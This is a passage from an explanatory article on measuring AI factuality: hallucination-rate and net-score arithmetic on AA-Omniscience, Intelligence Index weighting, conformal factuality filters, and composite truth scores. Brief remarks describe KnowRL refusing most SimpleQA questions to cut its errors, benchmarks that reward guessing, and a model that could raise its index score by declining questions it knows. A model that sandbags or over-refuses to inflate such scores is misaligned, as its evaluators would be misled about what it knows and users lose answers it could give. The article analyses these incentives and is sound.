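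The hallucination rate is easy to misread. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but by that definition right and wrong answers would add up to 142% of the total. The correct denominator is the 46% of responses that weren't correct, so about 40% of all responses are wrong, which is consistent with the reported net score of 13.

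A low hallucination rate doesn't show that a model knows much either, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates, at 4%, but LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. Jackson and colleagues found that smaller models tend to know fewer of the answers.

### When an answer pays

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, −*k* for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that has a chance *q* of being right can expect *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) from answering. This is above zero when

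*q* > *k* / (1 + *k*).

Choosing a penalty therefore amounts to choosing the confidence at which a model should start to answer:

| Penalty *k* | Answer when confidence exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 (AA-Omniscience) | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A penalty of 1 suits a user who, compared with getting no answer, loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one. Someone looking up drug doses would want a much larger penalty, and someone collecting ideas to check later would want a smaller one.

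The penalty can decide which model comes first. Suppose model A is right on 60% of the questions and wrong on 35%, while model B is right on 45% and wrong on 10%. If *k* is the penalty for each wrong answer, their scores are 60 − 35*k* and 45 − 10*k*, which are equal at *k* = 0.6. A leads by 42.5 to 40 when the penalty is 0.5, but B leads by 35 to 25 when it is 1.

A answers 95 of 100 questions and B answers 55. If they do equally well on B's 55, then 15 of A's other 40 answers are right and 25 are wrong. That is 37.5% right, which is the confidence threshold for *k* = 0.6. A leads when *k* is below 0.6 because the accuracy of its additional answers is then above the threshold.

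Something similar could happen at the top of the current ranking. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is no higher than 64, since three settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the first three places. Given its hallucination rate of 4%, its accuracy is then at most about 65%. If its accuracy is 60%, it is wrong on 1.6% of all questions and has a net score of about 58, well below Claude Fable 5.2's 67. On that assumption, Gemini would move ahead at any penalty above 1.8, and at a penalty of 3 it would lead by about 55 to 43.

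This calculation keeps the answers fixed, which may be unfair to Claude. The original test's instructions state that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong, but not how much better. That matters because a model that is 60% sure should answer if the penalty is 1 but abstain if it is 3. If the instructions had stated a penalty of 3, Claude Fable 5.2 might have abstained more often and kept its lead.

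Jackson and colleagues considered a smaller penalty because a model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth of 36 at launch. With a penalty of 0.5, a model that answers everything and is right half the time would score 25 instead of 0. Every real model attempted at least 42% of the questions.

A penalty for wrong answers can also raise a model's score sharply when the model has merely stopped answering most questions. The KnowRL model, for example, learned to refuse most of SimpleQA's 500 questions. Its wrong answers fell from 441 to 33, so its net score would have risen from −86 to −6, although it also gave fewer right answers.

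### OpenAI's argument about guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives the main theoretical case for such penalties. It argues that a model will make some errors after its initial training on text, because facts such as an obscure person's birthday follow no pattern and may appear only once. It also argues that later training doesn't stop models from guessing, because most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. With no penalty for wrong answers (*k* = 0), even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, so developers who want high scores have little reason to teach their models to abstain.

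Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. This is the formula above solved for *k*, so a threshold of 75% means a penalty of 3 points. They want the widely used benchmarks to adopt this, because a single hallucination test has little influence if all the others still reward guessing.

AA-Omniscience penalizes wrong answers but does not tell models how confident they should be before answering. Its results therefore depend partly on how each model interprets a vague request for caution. If the prompt stated a confidence threshold, a tester could also ask the same questions at 50%, 75% and 90% and see whether the model abstains more as the threshold rises.

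Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), accepts the argument for penalizing wrong answers on factual questions, but not on every task. In programming, for example, an attempt that might fail can still be useful. Running a program often reveals that it doesn't work, whereas an invented date looks just like a real one. Another objection is commercial, since many users may prefer a chatbot that always has an answer. Under Kalai and colleagues' proposal, developers could meet this objection by choosing a low confidence threshold for casual use, but they would then have less reason to reduce guessing.

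Recent results fit the view that models can learn to guess less without losing knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. If both models had an accuracy of 50%, this change alone would raise the net score by about 20 points. The lower rate doesn't prove that benchmark scoring caused the earlier guessing, since the two models may differ in many other ways.

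GPT-6.2 Astra's higher hallucination rate of 59% was measured on the version 1.1 questions, so it may not mean that OpenAI's models have started to guess more again. Dropping easy questions can explain little of the increase, because questions that a model gets right aren't in the denominator of its hallucination rate. Removing them lowers its accuracy but leaves the rate unchanged. The new and reworded questions could have had more effect.

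### Right answers that lower the Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis also includes AA-Omniscience in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for, but the index doesn't use the net score. According to its methodology page, version 5.0.1 gives accuracy a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%. The weights were 8% and 4% in version 4.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in June 2026.

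Let *A* be the accuracy and *B* the share of questions that the model neither answers correctly nor gets wrong. *B* consists of abstentions and partially correct answers. On the index's scale of 0 to 100, the two terms contribute

10*A* + 5*B*/(1 − *A*).

The table starts with a model that gets 80% of the questions right, gets 10% wrong and abstains on 10%, then changes its result on one question in a hundred.

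| Change | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Index points | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 10% | 10% | 10.50 | 70 |
| Abstention becomes right | 81% | 10% | 9% | 10.47 | 71 |
| Wrong becomes right | 81% | 9% | 10% | 10.73 | 72 |
| Wrong becomes abstention | 80% | 9% | 11% | 10.75 | 71 |

In the second row, the model answers one more question correctly and makes no additional mistakes, yet its score falls by 0.03 points. The same ten wrong answers are now divided by 19 instead of 20, so the hallucination rate rises from 50% to 52.6%. That lowers the score by 0.13 points, while the higher accuracy raises it by only 0.10. The last two rows are similarly odd, because replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the score more than replacing it with the right answer.

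The net score avoids both problems because it always divides by the total number of questions. Each additional right answer therefore raises it by the same amount, however the model handles the other questions.

In general, turning an abstention into a right answer lowers the combined value of the two index terms when the hallucination rate is above 2(1 − *A*). This can happen only if accuracy is above 50%, so it affected no model when AA-Omniscience appeared, because the best accuracy was then 39%. It does affect Claude Fable 5.2, whose accuracy of 79% puts the threshold at 42%, below its hallucination rate of about 57%.

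The practical effect is tiny and could change very few rankings. Claude Fable 5.2 could gain the most by declining about 3.5% of the questions it now answers correctly, which would add less than 0.06 points to its index score.

The formula has a larger consequence for guessing, because how confident a model must be to gain from an answer depends on its other answers. If a model is right on 20% of the questions and wrong on 20%, one more answer raises the two terms on average if its chance of being right is above 43%. If a model is right on 50% and wrong on 30%, the chance has to be above 71%. For the model in the table, even an answer that is certain to be right doesn't raise the two terms.

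Artificial Analysis could fix this without changing the weights by replacing the hallucination rate with *W*, the share of all questions answered wrongly. The two terms would then be 10*A* + 5(1 − *W*), which equals 5 + 10(*A* − 0.5*W*). The penalty for a wrong answer would be 0.5, the milder value that Jackson and colleagues considered, and the threshold would be fixed at 33%.

The index still rewards guessing elsewhere. HLE-Diamond, a set of difficult questions that makes up 10% of the index score, gives no credit for declining to answer. Models are instructed to state their confidence with each answer, but only correctness affects the score.

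### What abstaining reveals about calibration

Whether a model answers or abstains shows at most whether its confidence was above some threshold, which is much less information than measuring calibration requires. Two models that give identical answers get identical scores on AA-Omniscience, even if one would state 55% confidence in each answer and the other 99%.

Even a perfectly calibrated model can have a very high hallucination rate. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on every question and assigns 80% confidence to each answer. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it should answer every question. It will get 80% right and 20% wrong, for a net score of 60 and a hallucination rate of 100%, because it never abstains. Declining every question would reduce both the rate and the score to 0.

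The net score has a different weakness, since it mixes knowledge with abstention. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly and the other 30% incorrectly scores 40. A model that answers 40% correctly and abstains on the rest gets the same score, even though the first has more knowledge and the second is much better at abstaining when it lacks the answer.

One could test more directly whether a model abstains too often by making it answer the questions it had declined. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the model abstained too often if 70% of these forced answers were right, but abstaining was sensible if only 10% were. This test would still not show whether answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

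For that, a test needs the probabilities themselves. Artificial Analysis uses them in its Decision Index, which covers models that choose among fixed options and give a probability for each. It includes a version of AA-Omniscience with "I don't know" as one of the options. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced a new main measure for this index, the Decision Score. If *p* is the probability of the chosen answer, and *c* is now 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question scores

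50 × (1 + *c* − (*p* − *c*)²).

The squared term is the Brier score for that answer. Artificial Analysis also describes the Decision Score as the average payoff, over every confidence threshold, of answering when confidence is above the threshold and passing the question on otherwise.

Adding *k* to the payoffs 1, −*k* and 0 and dividing by 1 + *k* turns them into 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *k*/(1 + *k*) for abstaining, which is the threshold *t*. A model that answers whenever *p* is above *t* gets *c* for thresholds from 0 to *p*, and *t* for thresholds from *p* to 1. The average over all thresholds is *cp* + (1 − *p*²)/2, and multiplying by 100 gives the Decision Score. The score therefore doesn't depend on a single penalty, but it does depend on the choice to weight all thresholds equally.

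Suppose two models are each right on 60% of the questions, but one gives every chosen answer a probability of 0.60 and the other gives 0.99. The first gets a Decision Score of 68.0 and the second gets 60.4, so overconfidence lowers the score by 7.6 points. If both models answered every question, their net scores would be the same. Like the Brier score, the Decision Score also rises with accuracy, so a model that is right on 80% of the questions and always gives 0.99 scores 80.2, well above the perfectly calibrated model's 68.0.

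## Filtering claims to a chosen error rate: conformal factuality

Conformal factuality deletes individual claims from an answer and keeps the rest, whereas abstaining on the whole question also withholds the parts the model would have gotten right. The user chooses an error rate, such as 10%, and the method uses a set of labeled answers to find the minimum score a claim needs to stay. At most 10% of filtered answers should then contain an unsupported claim. The scores don't have to be calibrated or even be probabilities.

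*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality and tested it on GPT-4, which is now obsolete. The method adapts conformal prediction, an older statistical technique that uses a predictor's past errors to limit its future error rate.

### Setting the threshold

1. A program splits each of *n* answers into atomic claims, and people or a verifier label every claim as supported or unsupported.
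2. A scoring function gives each claim a number, which should be higher for claims that are more likely to have support.
3. For each answer, the program finds the required value, which is the highest score of any unsupported claim. Deleting every claim at or below this value removes all the errors. If an answer has no unsupported claims, its required value is lower than any score.
4. The program sorts the *n* required values from smallest to largest. The threshold is the value at position *k* = (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the chosen error rate.
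5. The program splits and scores a new answer in the same way and keeps only the claims above the threshold. A language model joins them into a text.

Suppose a labeled answer has five claims with scores of 0.95, 0.88, 0.71, 0.64 and 0.30, and the claims at 0.71 and 0.30 are unsupported. The required threshold is 0.71, which removes both unsupported claims but also the correct one at 0.64, leaving two correct claims.

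With 99 labeled answers and an error rate of 10%, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 required values. If that value is 0.82, the program deletes every claim in a new answer that scores 0.82 or less.

The new answer has a required value too, although nobody knows it. The method assumes that the 99 old answers and the new one are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 100 is equally likely. The new required value is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The filter removes every unsupported claim if the rank is 90 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. In general,

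1 − α ≤ P(no unsupported claim remains) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1),

where the upper limit assumes that no two required values are equal. If α is below 1/(*n* + 1), there are too few labeled answers to set a threshold, and the program has to delete everything. An error rate of 10% therefore takes at least 9 labeled answers, and 1% takes at least 99.

Answers are exchangeable if their questions are drawn independently from one population, and the same model, claim splitter and scoring function are used for every question.

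The 90% is also an average over the sets of labeled answers that could have been drawn. A set with unusually few errors gives a threshold that is too low, and that threshold is then applied to every later answer. With 99 labeled answers, the success rate varies from one set to another with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Mohri and Hashimoto set thresholds on 25 answers at a time and measured a standard deviation of about 9 points, part of which comes from testing on only 25 others.

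### Any score works, at a price

The argument uses only the ranks of the required values, so it holds for any scoring function, including a weighted sum with arbitrary weights. Changing the scores without changing their order doesn't affect which claims are kept. If a developer squares every score between 0 and 1, for example, the threshold of 0.82 becomes 0.67. Different weights matter only if they change the order of the claims. The developer must choose the weights before using the labeled answers to set the threshold, because tuning both on the same answers would break the guarantee.

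A poor score makes the filter delete more supported claims. Suppose every answer has eight supported and two unsupported claims. If the score ranks every supported claim above every unsupported one, the filter keeps all eight. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, the higher of the two unsupported claims falls below 0.949 in 90% of answers, so with many labeled answers the threshold is about 0.949. The filter then keeps only 5% of the supported claims and leaves 59% of answers empty. The guarantee still holds because an empty answer contains no unsupported claim, but about a quarter of the remaining 41%, the only answers a user sees, contain one.

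Fitting the weights of a composite score can let a filter keep more claims at the same error rate. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) combined four scores for answers to medical questions, including the model's self-assessment and how often a claim recurred in repeated answers. They learned the weights on separate data so that the filter would keep as many claims as possible. At an error rate of 10%, it kept 39% of claims on average, compared with 24% when it used recurrence alone.

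Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* that small entailment models scored claims as well as or better than language models, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

### How many claims remain

Mohri and Hashimoto labeled 50 answers by hand for each of three sets of questions. Before filtering, fewer than a third of GPT-4's biographies were free of unsupported claims. The filter raised this to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. On questions from Google searches, deleting about a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points.

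The losses were often much larger in a 2026 test of multi-hop retrieval, in which a system searches several times and uses what it finds to write the next query. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, allowed up to three searches per question. They scored each claim by a product of two similarities, using the document that gives the highest product:

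score = similarity(question, document) × similarity(claim, document).

Negative products count as 0. If a document has a similarity of 0.8 to the question and 0.7 to the claim, the claim scores 0.56. The score measures how close the texts are in meaning, not whether the document supports the claim. For example, a claim that dates the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault to 1514 would probably score almost as high as one with the correct year, 1515.

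Rehman and Yeh used 60 questions from each of three datasets. They set the threshold on 30 answers, tested it on the other 30, and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The table shows the share of claims kept at each chosen error rate.

| Model and questions | 20% | 15% | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 68% | 47% | 32% | 20% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 83% | 53% | 41% | 30% | 15% |
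| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 63% | 48% | 41% | 34% | 28% |
| GPT-4o-mini, HotpotQA | 53% | 38% | 28% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Natural Questions | 45% | 30% | 20% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, TriviaQA | 81% | 69% | 60% | 50% | 31% |

Part of the steep drop at 5% comes from the small number of labeled answers. With *n* = 30, *k* is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, or 30, so the threshold is the highest of the 30 required values, which comes from the single worst answer. The expected success rate is 30/31, or 96.8%, and the measured rates were between 95.8% and 97.2%. More labeled answers would allow a slightly lower threshold.

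Most of these successes were answers with no claims left. At the 5% error rate, GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions had a success rate of 96.4%, but only 9.7% of them still contained any claims, and 72% of those were fully supported. Of the claims the filter kept, 87% were supported at the 20% error rate but only 82% at the stricter 5% rate, so the highest-scoring claims were not the most reliable.

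Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers are non-empty, how many of those contain no errors, and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question. These measures reveal the problem but don't extend the guarantee to non-empty answers.

Better scores and a different deletion rule can save many claims. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, asked three language models for the probability that each claim is true and took a weighted average. Their program, MACI, sorts the claims from highest to lowest and multiplies the probabilities until the product would fall below a calibrated threshold. With scores of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80, the products are 0.95, 0.855 and 0.684, so a threshold of 0.8 keeps two claims. (MACI sometimes keeps one more claim at random to avoid being too strict.) Noh and colleagues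 compared it with the methods of Mohri and Hashimoto and of Cherian and colleagues:

| Questions and method | Kept at 20% | Kept at 10% | Kept at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Mohri and Hashimoto | 6% | 2% | 1% |
| Medical, Cherian and colleagues | 56% | 31% | 18% |
| Medical, MACI | 71% | 50% | 30% |
| Biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| Biographies, Cherian and colleagues | 19% | 11% | 6% |
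| Biographies, MACI | 43% | 25% | 13% |

In Mohri and Hashimoto's own test on biographies, the original method kept around half of the claims, rather than 2%, at the 20% error rate. The share of claims kept therefore depends heavily on the answers, labels and claim scores, as well as on the method.

### Failures on particular topics

A success rate of 90% can be the average of 99% on one topic and 81% on another, equally common topic. Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, measured such differences between eight topics, using 300 answers per topic from each model. At a chosen error rate of 20%, using the same threshold for every topic gave Gemma 3 12B a success rate of 88% for films but only 65% for artworks.

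One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each topic. This gives a guarantee for every topic, but each topic needs enough labeled answers of its own, and someone has to define the topics in advance. Cherian and colleagues generalize this to overlapping groups, and MACI also sets its thresholds by group. A useful guarantee for every individual question is impossible without further assumptions about the data.

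Rubashevskii and colleagues adapt the threshold to the prompt without using topic labels. Their claim score *u* measures uncertainty, so lower is better. A small neural network reads a numerical representation of the prompt and estimates τ, the level of uncertainty up to which claims in the answer are likely to be safe. The filter keeps a claim if

*u*/τ ≤ *q*,

where *q* is one threshold for all prompts. The network learns from 30% of the answers, another 40% determine *q*, and the rest serve as the test. Dividing by τ leaves the order of claims within an answer unchanged but changes their order across answers. Because *q* comes from answers that the network hasn't seen, the overall guarantee holds even if the network's estimates are poor.

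The success rate for artworks rose from 65% to 81%, and the rate for films fell from 88% to 80%. Across the eight topics, the average distance from the 80% target shrank from 6.5 points to 0.9 for Gemma and from 3.6 to 0.9 for Mistral 7B. But results for single topics varied more between random splits, with a standard deviation of about 6 points instead of 4.

The adaptive threshold distributed the deletions differently but did not reduce them much. It kept about 18% of claims for Gemma and 16% for Mistral, almost the same as the single threshold, and deleted more than 80% of the correct claims for both models. These losses are heavy given that the allowed error rate was as high as 20%, and only a better claim score could reduce them substantially.

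### When the questions or the model change

The guarantee no longer applies if new answers differ systematically from the labeled ones. Chen and colleagues set thresholds on answers by GPT-4 and applied them to answers by Qwen3-4B. The success rate could fall below its target, especially at strict error rates, and the drop was largest in mathematics. The success rate also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims in the test answers with plausible false ones.

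Adding false claims to the labeled answers as well restored the success rate if the share was large enough. But this raised the threshold, and many more answers came out empty. A developer also wouldn't know in advance how many such claims to expect.

If only the mix of questions has changed, the developer can give more weight to labeled answers whose questions resemble the new ones. Noh and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on easy medical questions and applying them to hard ones. At a chosen error rate of 20%, the success rates in three groups of questions were 68%, 65% and 77% instead of the target 80%. They then trained a classifier to tell new questions from old ones and used it to resample the labeled answers. Resampling changed the rates to 76%, 84% and 75%, closer to the target on average but still too low in two groups.

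*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar weighting based on the meaning of the prompts. In tests on multiple-choice questions rather than claim filtering, it came closer to the target than ordinary conformal prediction. Both approaches need a sample of the new questions, but no labels for them. Both also assume that the model errs as often as before on questions of the same kind, so they can't correct for a switch to another model, which requires newly labeled answers.

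### No probability for a single claim

The guarantee applies to whole answers. Suppose each filtered answer keeps ten claims and 10% of answers contain an error. If each faulty answer has one false claim, 1% of all kept claims are false, but if all ten of its claims are false, the share is 10%. The guarantee is the same in both cases, and it doesn't depend on how far above the threshold each kept claim scored.

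Cherian and colleagues instead give each filtered answer its own probability of containing no false claims. Their program predicts which error rate would keep at least 70% of the claims, filters the answer at that rate and shows the user the resulting probability. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, filtering for a fixed 90% guarantee would have deleted almost the whole answer, while filtering for a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. On medical questions, the probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched well with how often the filtered answers had no false claims.

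Noh and colleagues object that this doesn't suit uses such as medicine, where the error rate has to be low and fixed. On biographies, the adaptive version kept 26% of claims with a 72% success rate, while MACI kept 28% with a 90% success rate.

Mohri and Hashimoto describe another variant, which guarantees that at least a chosen share, such as 70%, of the claims kept in an answer have support. They found that it kept few additional claims. A developer who needs a probability for each claim can fit a recalibration map, such as a logistic regression, to the same labeled claims, but the conformal guarantee doesn't cover the resulting probabilities.

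### Labels from a language model

"Unsupported" means whatever the labels mean, and the labels often come from a language model. In Rehman and Yeh's test, the model that wrote the answers also judged the claims. If δ is the probability that a filtered answer contains an unsupported claim that the verifier would wrongly accept, the guarantee weakens to

P(no unsupported claim remains) ≥ 1 − α − δ.

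Even a careful verifier can make δ large. In Amatya and colleagues' audit of VeriScore, about 3% of the accepted claims that the annotators agreed on were unsupported. If this rate applied to every kept claim and the errors were independent, 14% of answers with five accepted claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. With a nominal success rate of 90%, the actual rate would then be about 77%.

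Random labeling errors have the opposite effect, because a single high-scoring true claim mislabeled "unsupported" raises its answer's required value. In an experiment in *IntroConformal* (2026) with a model that describes images, randomly flipping 5% of the labels increased the share of empty answers from 25% to 54%, and flipping 15% increased it to 77%. The error rate stayed below its limit throughout. A verifier that systematically accepts certain false claims could instead make the threshold too low.

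*Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes measuring a judge's error rates on a small set of high-quality labels and accounting for them in a statistical test. The test certifies a whole model, so it doesn't directly provide a threshold for deleting claims. Checking the labels by hand is more direct but requires a large enough sample. Rubashevskii and colleagues compared GPT-4o's labels with human judgments on only 40 claims, too few to measure an error rate of a few percent.

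Mohri and Hashimoto labeled all their answers themselves after finding extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. Other developers could feasibly do the same, since 99 answers with 20 claims each require about 2,000 judgments.

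## Where the cases agree and differ: how much the formula matters

The table compares the seven cases. CRED-1 and Knowledge-Based Trust have a row each because they score sources in such different ways.

| Case | What it scores | Components | Who set the weights | What the number means | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers' verdicts | A model | Matches with published verdicts | Researchers, through cut-offs and the spacing of verdicts | Share of verdicts matched | Only for the models' confidence |
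| FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore | A long answer or a model | Claims with support, and a target K for F1 | Designers: every claim counts equally | Share of claims with support; F1 has no unit | None as a probability, only comparisons with human labels |
| CRED-1 | A website | Category, Iffy score, fact-checks, popularity, age | Designers, by hand | Position on a scale | None |
| Knowledge-Based Trust | A web page or site | Facts on the page, agreement with other pages, extraction errors | Nobody: the method estimates them from data | Probability that a fact on the page is correct | Yes for single facts, none for sites |
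| BSDetector | One answer | Agreement between answers, self-assessment | Designers: 0.7 and 0.3 | Position on a scale | None by its designers; later tests found ECEs from 0.12 to 0.50 |
| R2VC | One verdict | Six signals, then a calibrator with seven inputs | Designers for the signals, labeled data for the calibrator | Probability that the verdict is right | Yes: ECE of 0.0125 on FEVER |
| AA-Omniscience | A model | Right and wrong answers | Artificial Analysis: 1 and −1 | Right minus wrong answers per 100 questions | None |
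| Conformal factuality | An answer after deletions | Any claim score, plus labeled answers | The developer picks the score, the user the error rate | Minimum chance that no unsupported claim remains | Yes for whole answers, none for single claims |

Every score depends on choices its designers made, even when the formula has no visible weights. Counting all claims equally is a weighting, and so is scoring Half True as 0.6. The cases differ most in what their numbers mean. Only Knowledge-Based Trust and R2VC aim to estimate a probability for a single fact or verdict, and R2VC's probability comes from its fitted calibrator, not from its hand-weighted sum. A bad formula does the least harm in conformal factuality, where poor weights cause more supported claims to be deleted but don't break the guarantee.

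### Five ways to combine the same three numbers

Suppose a claim has a verification score of 0.9, a source score of 0.4 and a confidence of 0.8. The table shows the combined score under five common rules, and how each result changes when the source score is left out.

| Rule | Calculation | Score | Without the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 | 0.29 | 0.72 |
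| Minimum | the lowest of the three | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| One minus the product of the doubts | 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Sum of log-odds | odds of 9 × 0.67 × 4 = 24 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

A program that accepts claims above 0.5 would accept this one under three of the rules and reject it under the other two.

Taking the mean assumes that a high score on one component makes up for a low score on another at a fixed rate. With equal weights, a ten-point increase in confidence offsets a ten-point drop in source reliability, no matter how unreliable the source already is.

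Multiplying the numbers makes sense when every step has to go right. If the numbers are the probabilities that the program found the right document, that the document is correct and that the verifier read it properly, and if these are independent, the product is the probability that all three hold. The product underestimates the probability that the claim is true, because a claim can be true even if its source is worthless.

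If nobody knows how the three conditions are related, their joint probability can be as high as the minimum of the three values, 0.4, or as low as 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.8 − 2 = 0.1. So even someone who is sure that all three conditions must hold can say only that the joint probability is between 0.1 and 0.4.

One minus the product of the doubts treats the components as independent ways of establishing the claim, so the claim fails only if they all do. Under this rule, no component can lower the score. The source rating of 0.4 raises it, and so would a rating of 0.01.

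Adding log-odds treats each number as a probability that the claim is true, based on separate evidence and starting from even odds. A source that is right 40% of the time then counts slightly against the claim. Knowledge-Based Trust combines pages in a similar way. The rule works only if the numbers are real probabilities and the evidence is independent, and a model's confidence is hardly independent of a web page in its training data.

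The right rule therefore depends on what the numbers mean. If 0.4 is a CRED-1 rating rather than a frequency, none of the probabilistic readings applies, and the mean of 0.70 is just a score on another scale.

### A change of scale can reverse an order

Claim A has components of 0.9 and 0.4, and claim B has 0.7 and 0.58. A has the higher mean, 0.65 to 0.64. Replacing the first component by its square root turns 0.9 into 0.949 and 0.7 into 0.837, and B then has the higher mean, 0.71 to 0.67. The square root preserves the order of the claims on the first component but compresses the differences near the top of the scale.

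Developers make such changes without noticing. If the first component is the probability of a two-token answer, replacing the product of the two token probabilities with their geometric mean takes exactly this square root. Neither version is wrong, so whether A ranks above B depends on a technical choice that few users would think to ask about.

*FinTrace* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well 13 models use software tools to answer financial questions, uses a different scale. The overall score is the mean of nine metrics. Six are grades from 1 to 5 by a language model, which the published figures divide by five, so the lowest possible value for each is 0.2 instead of 0. Two others measure efficiency, meaning how well the model avoids unnecessary steps. A model with no correct tool calls, the lowest grades and perfect efficiency marks would score (0 + 1 + 1 + 6 × 0.2)/9 = 0.36.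 The weakest model tested, Qwen-3.5-9B, scored 0.412, with perfect marks on both efficiency metrics because it hardly used the tools.

Mapping a grade of 1 to 0 and a grade of 5 to 1 would lower that model's score to 0.29 and lower the score of the leader, Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.788 to 0.740. The order of all 13 models would stay the same.

### A component's weight is not its influence

Readers usually take a weight of one third to mean that a component decides a third of the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, show why this is wrong with the example of a university dean who gives publications, teaching and administrative work equal weight. They measure a component's influence by its squared correlation with the total. (Their general measure, which also covers curved relationships, is the share by which the total's variance would fall on average if the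 component were fixed.)

If the three components are uncorrelated and publications have a variance of 7 while the others have a variance of 1, publications have an influence of 7/9, or 0.78, and the others 0.11 each. (The paper prints 0.016 for the others, which must be a mistake, since the three values have to add up to 1.) Even if the dean gives all three the same variance, correlation causes a similar problem. If teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each has an influence of 0.66, compared with 0.23 for publications, although the formula still gives each component a weight of one third.

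The same happens in a truth score. Suppose verification, source and confidence are uncorrelated, have equal weights and have standard deviations of 0.05, 0.30 and 0.10. The source rating then accounts for 0.09/0.1025, or 88%, of the variance in the total, and verification accounts for 2%. A score that its makers describe as mainly a check against evidence would therefore rank claims mostly by website.

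A component doesn't affect the comparison between models if they all score the same on it. *StoreBench* (Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang, 2026) tests AI agents that run a simulated online clothing store. It gives a weight of 0.1 to continuity, the share of working periods that the agent attended. All seven models scored 1.000 on continuity, so it adds 0.1 to every model's score.

The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) warns of double counting when two components measure the same thing, because their weights then add up. This clearly happens in CRED-1, where one organization's rating determines both the category and the Iffy score of most sites. Adjusting the weights may not give each component the influence its makers intended. Paruolo and colleagues examined six well-known indices, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that in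 most cases no set of positive weights could achieve this, because the components were too closely correlated.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, give a limit for the opposite problem, components that disagree. If two standardized components have a correlation of ρ, the best a positively weighted sum can do is to have a correlation of

√((1 + ρ)/2)

with both. Equal weights achieve this. For ρ = 0.96 the limit is 0.99, so the total represents both components almost perfectly. For ρ = 0 it is 0.71, and for ρ = −0.64, which they measured between a mathematics test and a reasoning test in a group of 188 models, it is 0.42. A single number is then a poor summary of either component, whatever the weights.

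### Decimals without error bars

A score of 0.70 looks more exact than "fairly likely", but the second decimal often carries no information. Suppose the three components of the earlier claim have standard errors of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.05, with independent errors. The mean then has a standard error of

√(0.05² + 0.15² + 0.05²)/3 ≈ 0.055,

and a range of two standard errors runs from 0.59 to 0.81. A cut-off at 0.72 would separate this claim from one that scores 0.73 on the basis of noise.

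Measured errors can be larger. *Skill-Use* (2026), a test of whether AI agents follow files of written instructions, scored the same pieces of work three times. The scores for one piece of work had a typical standard deviation of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages over many tasks vary less than the score for a single answer.

Error bars can also understate uncertainty. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (Liu and Ren, 2026) measured how far eight models change their manner when a user asks for their own view instead of expert opinion. The top three models scored 0.805, 0.782 and 0.781, with heavily overlapping 95% intervals about 0.07 wide. Liu and Ren note that the real uncertainty is greater, because they asked each question only once and held one component fixed when calculating the intervals.

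An error bar around a mean score of 0.70 shows how much the mean might change with new data. It doesn't account for the choice of formula, and multiplying the same three numbers instead of averaging them gives 0.29.

### The defence of simple weights

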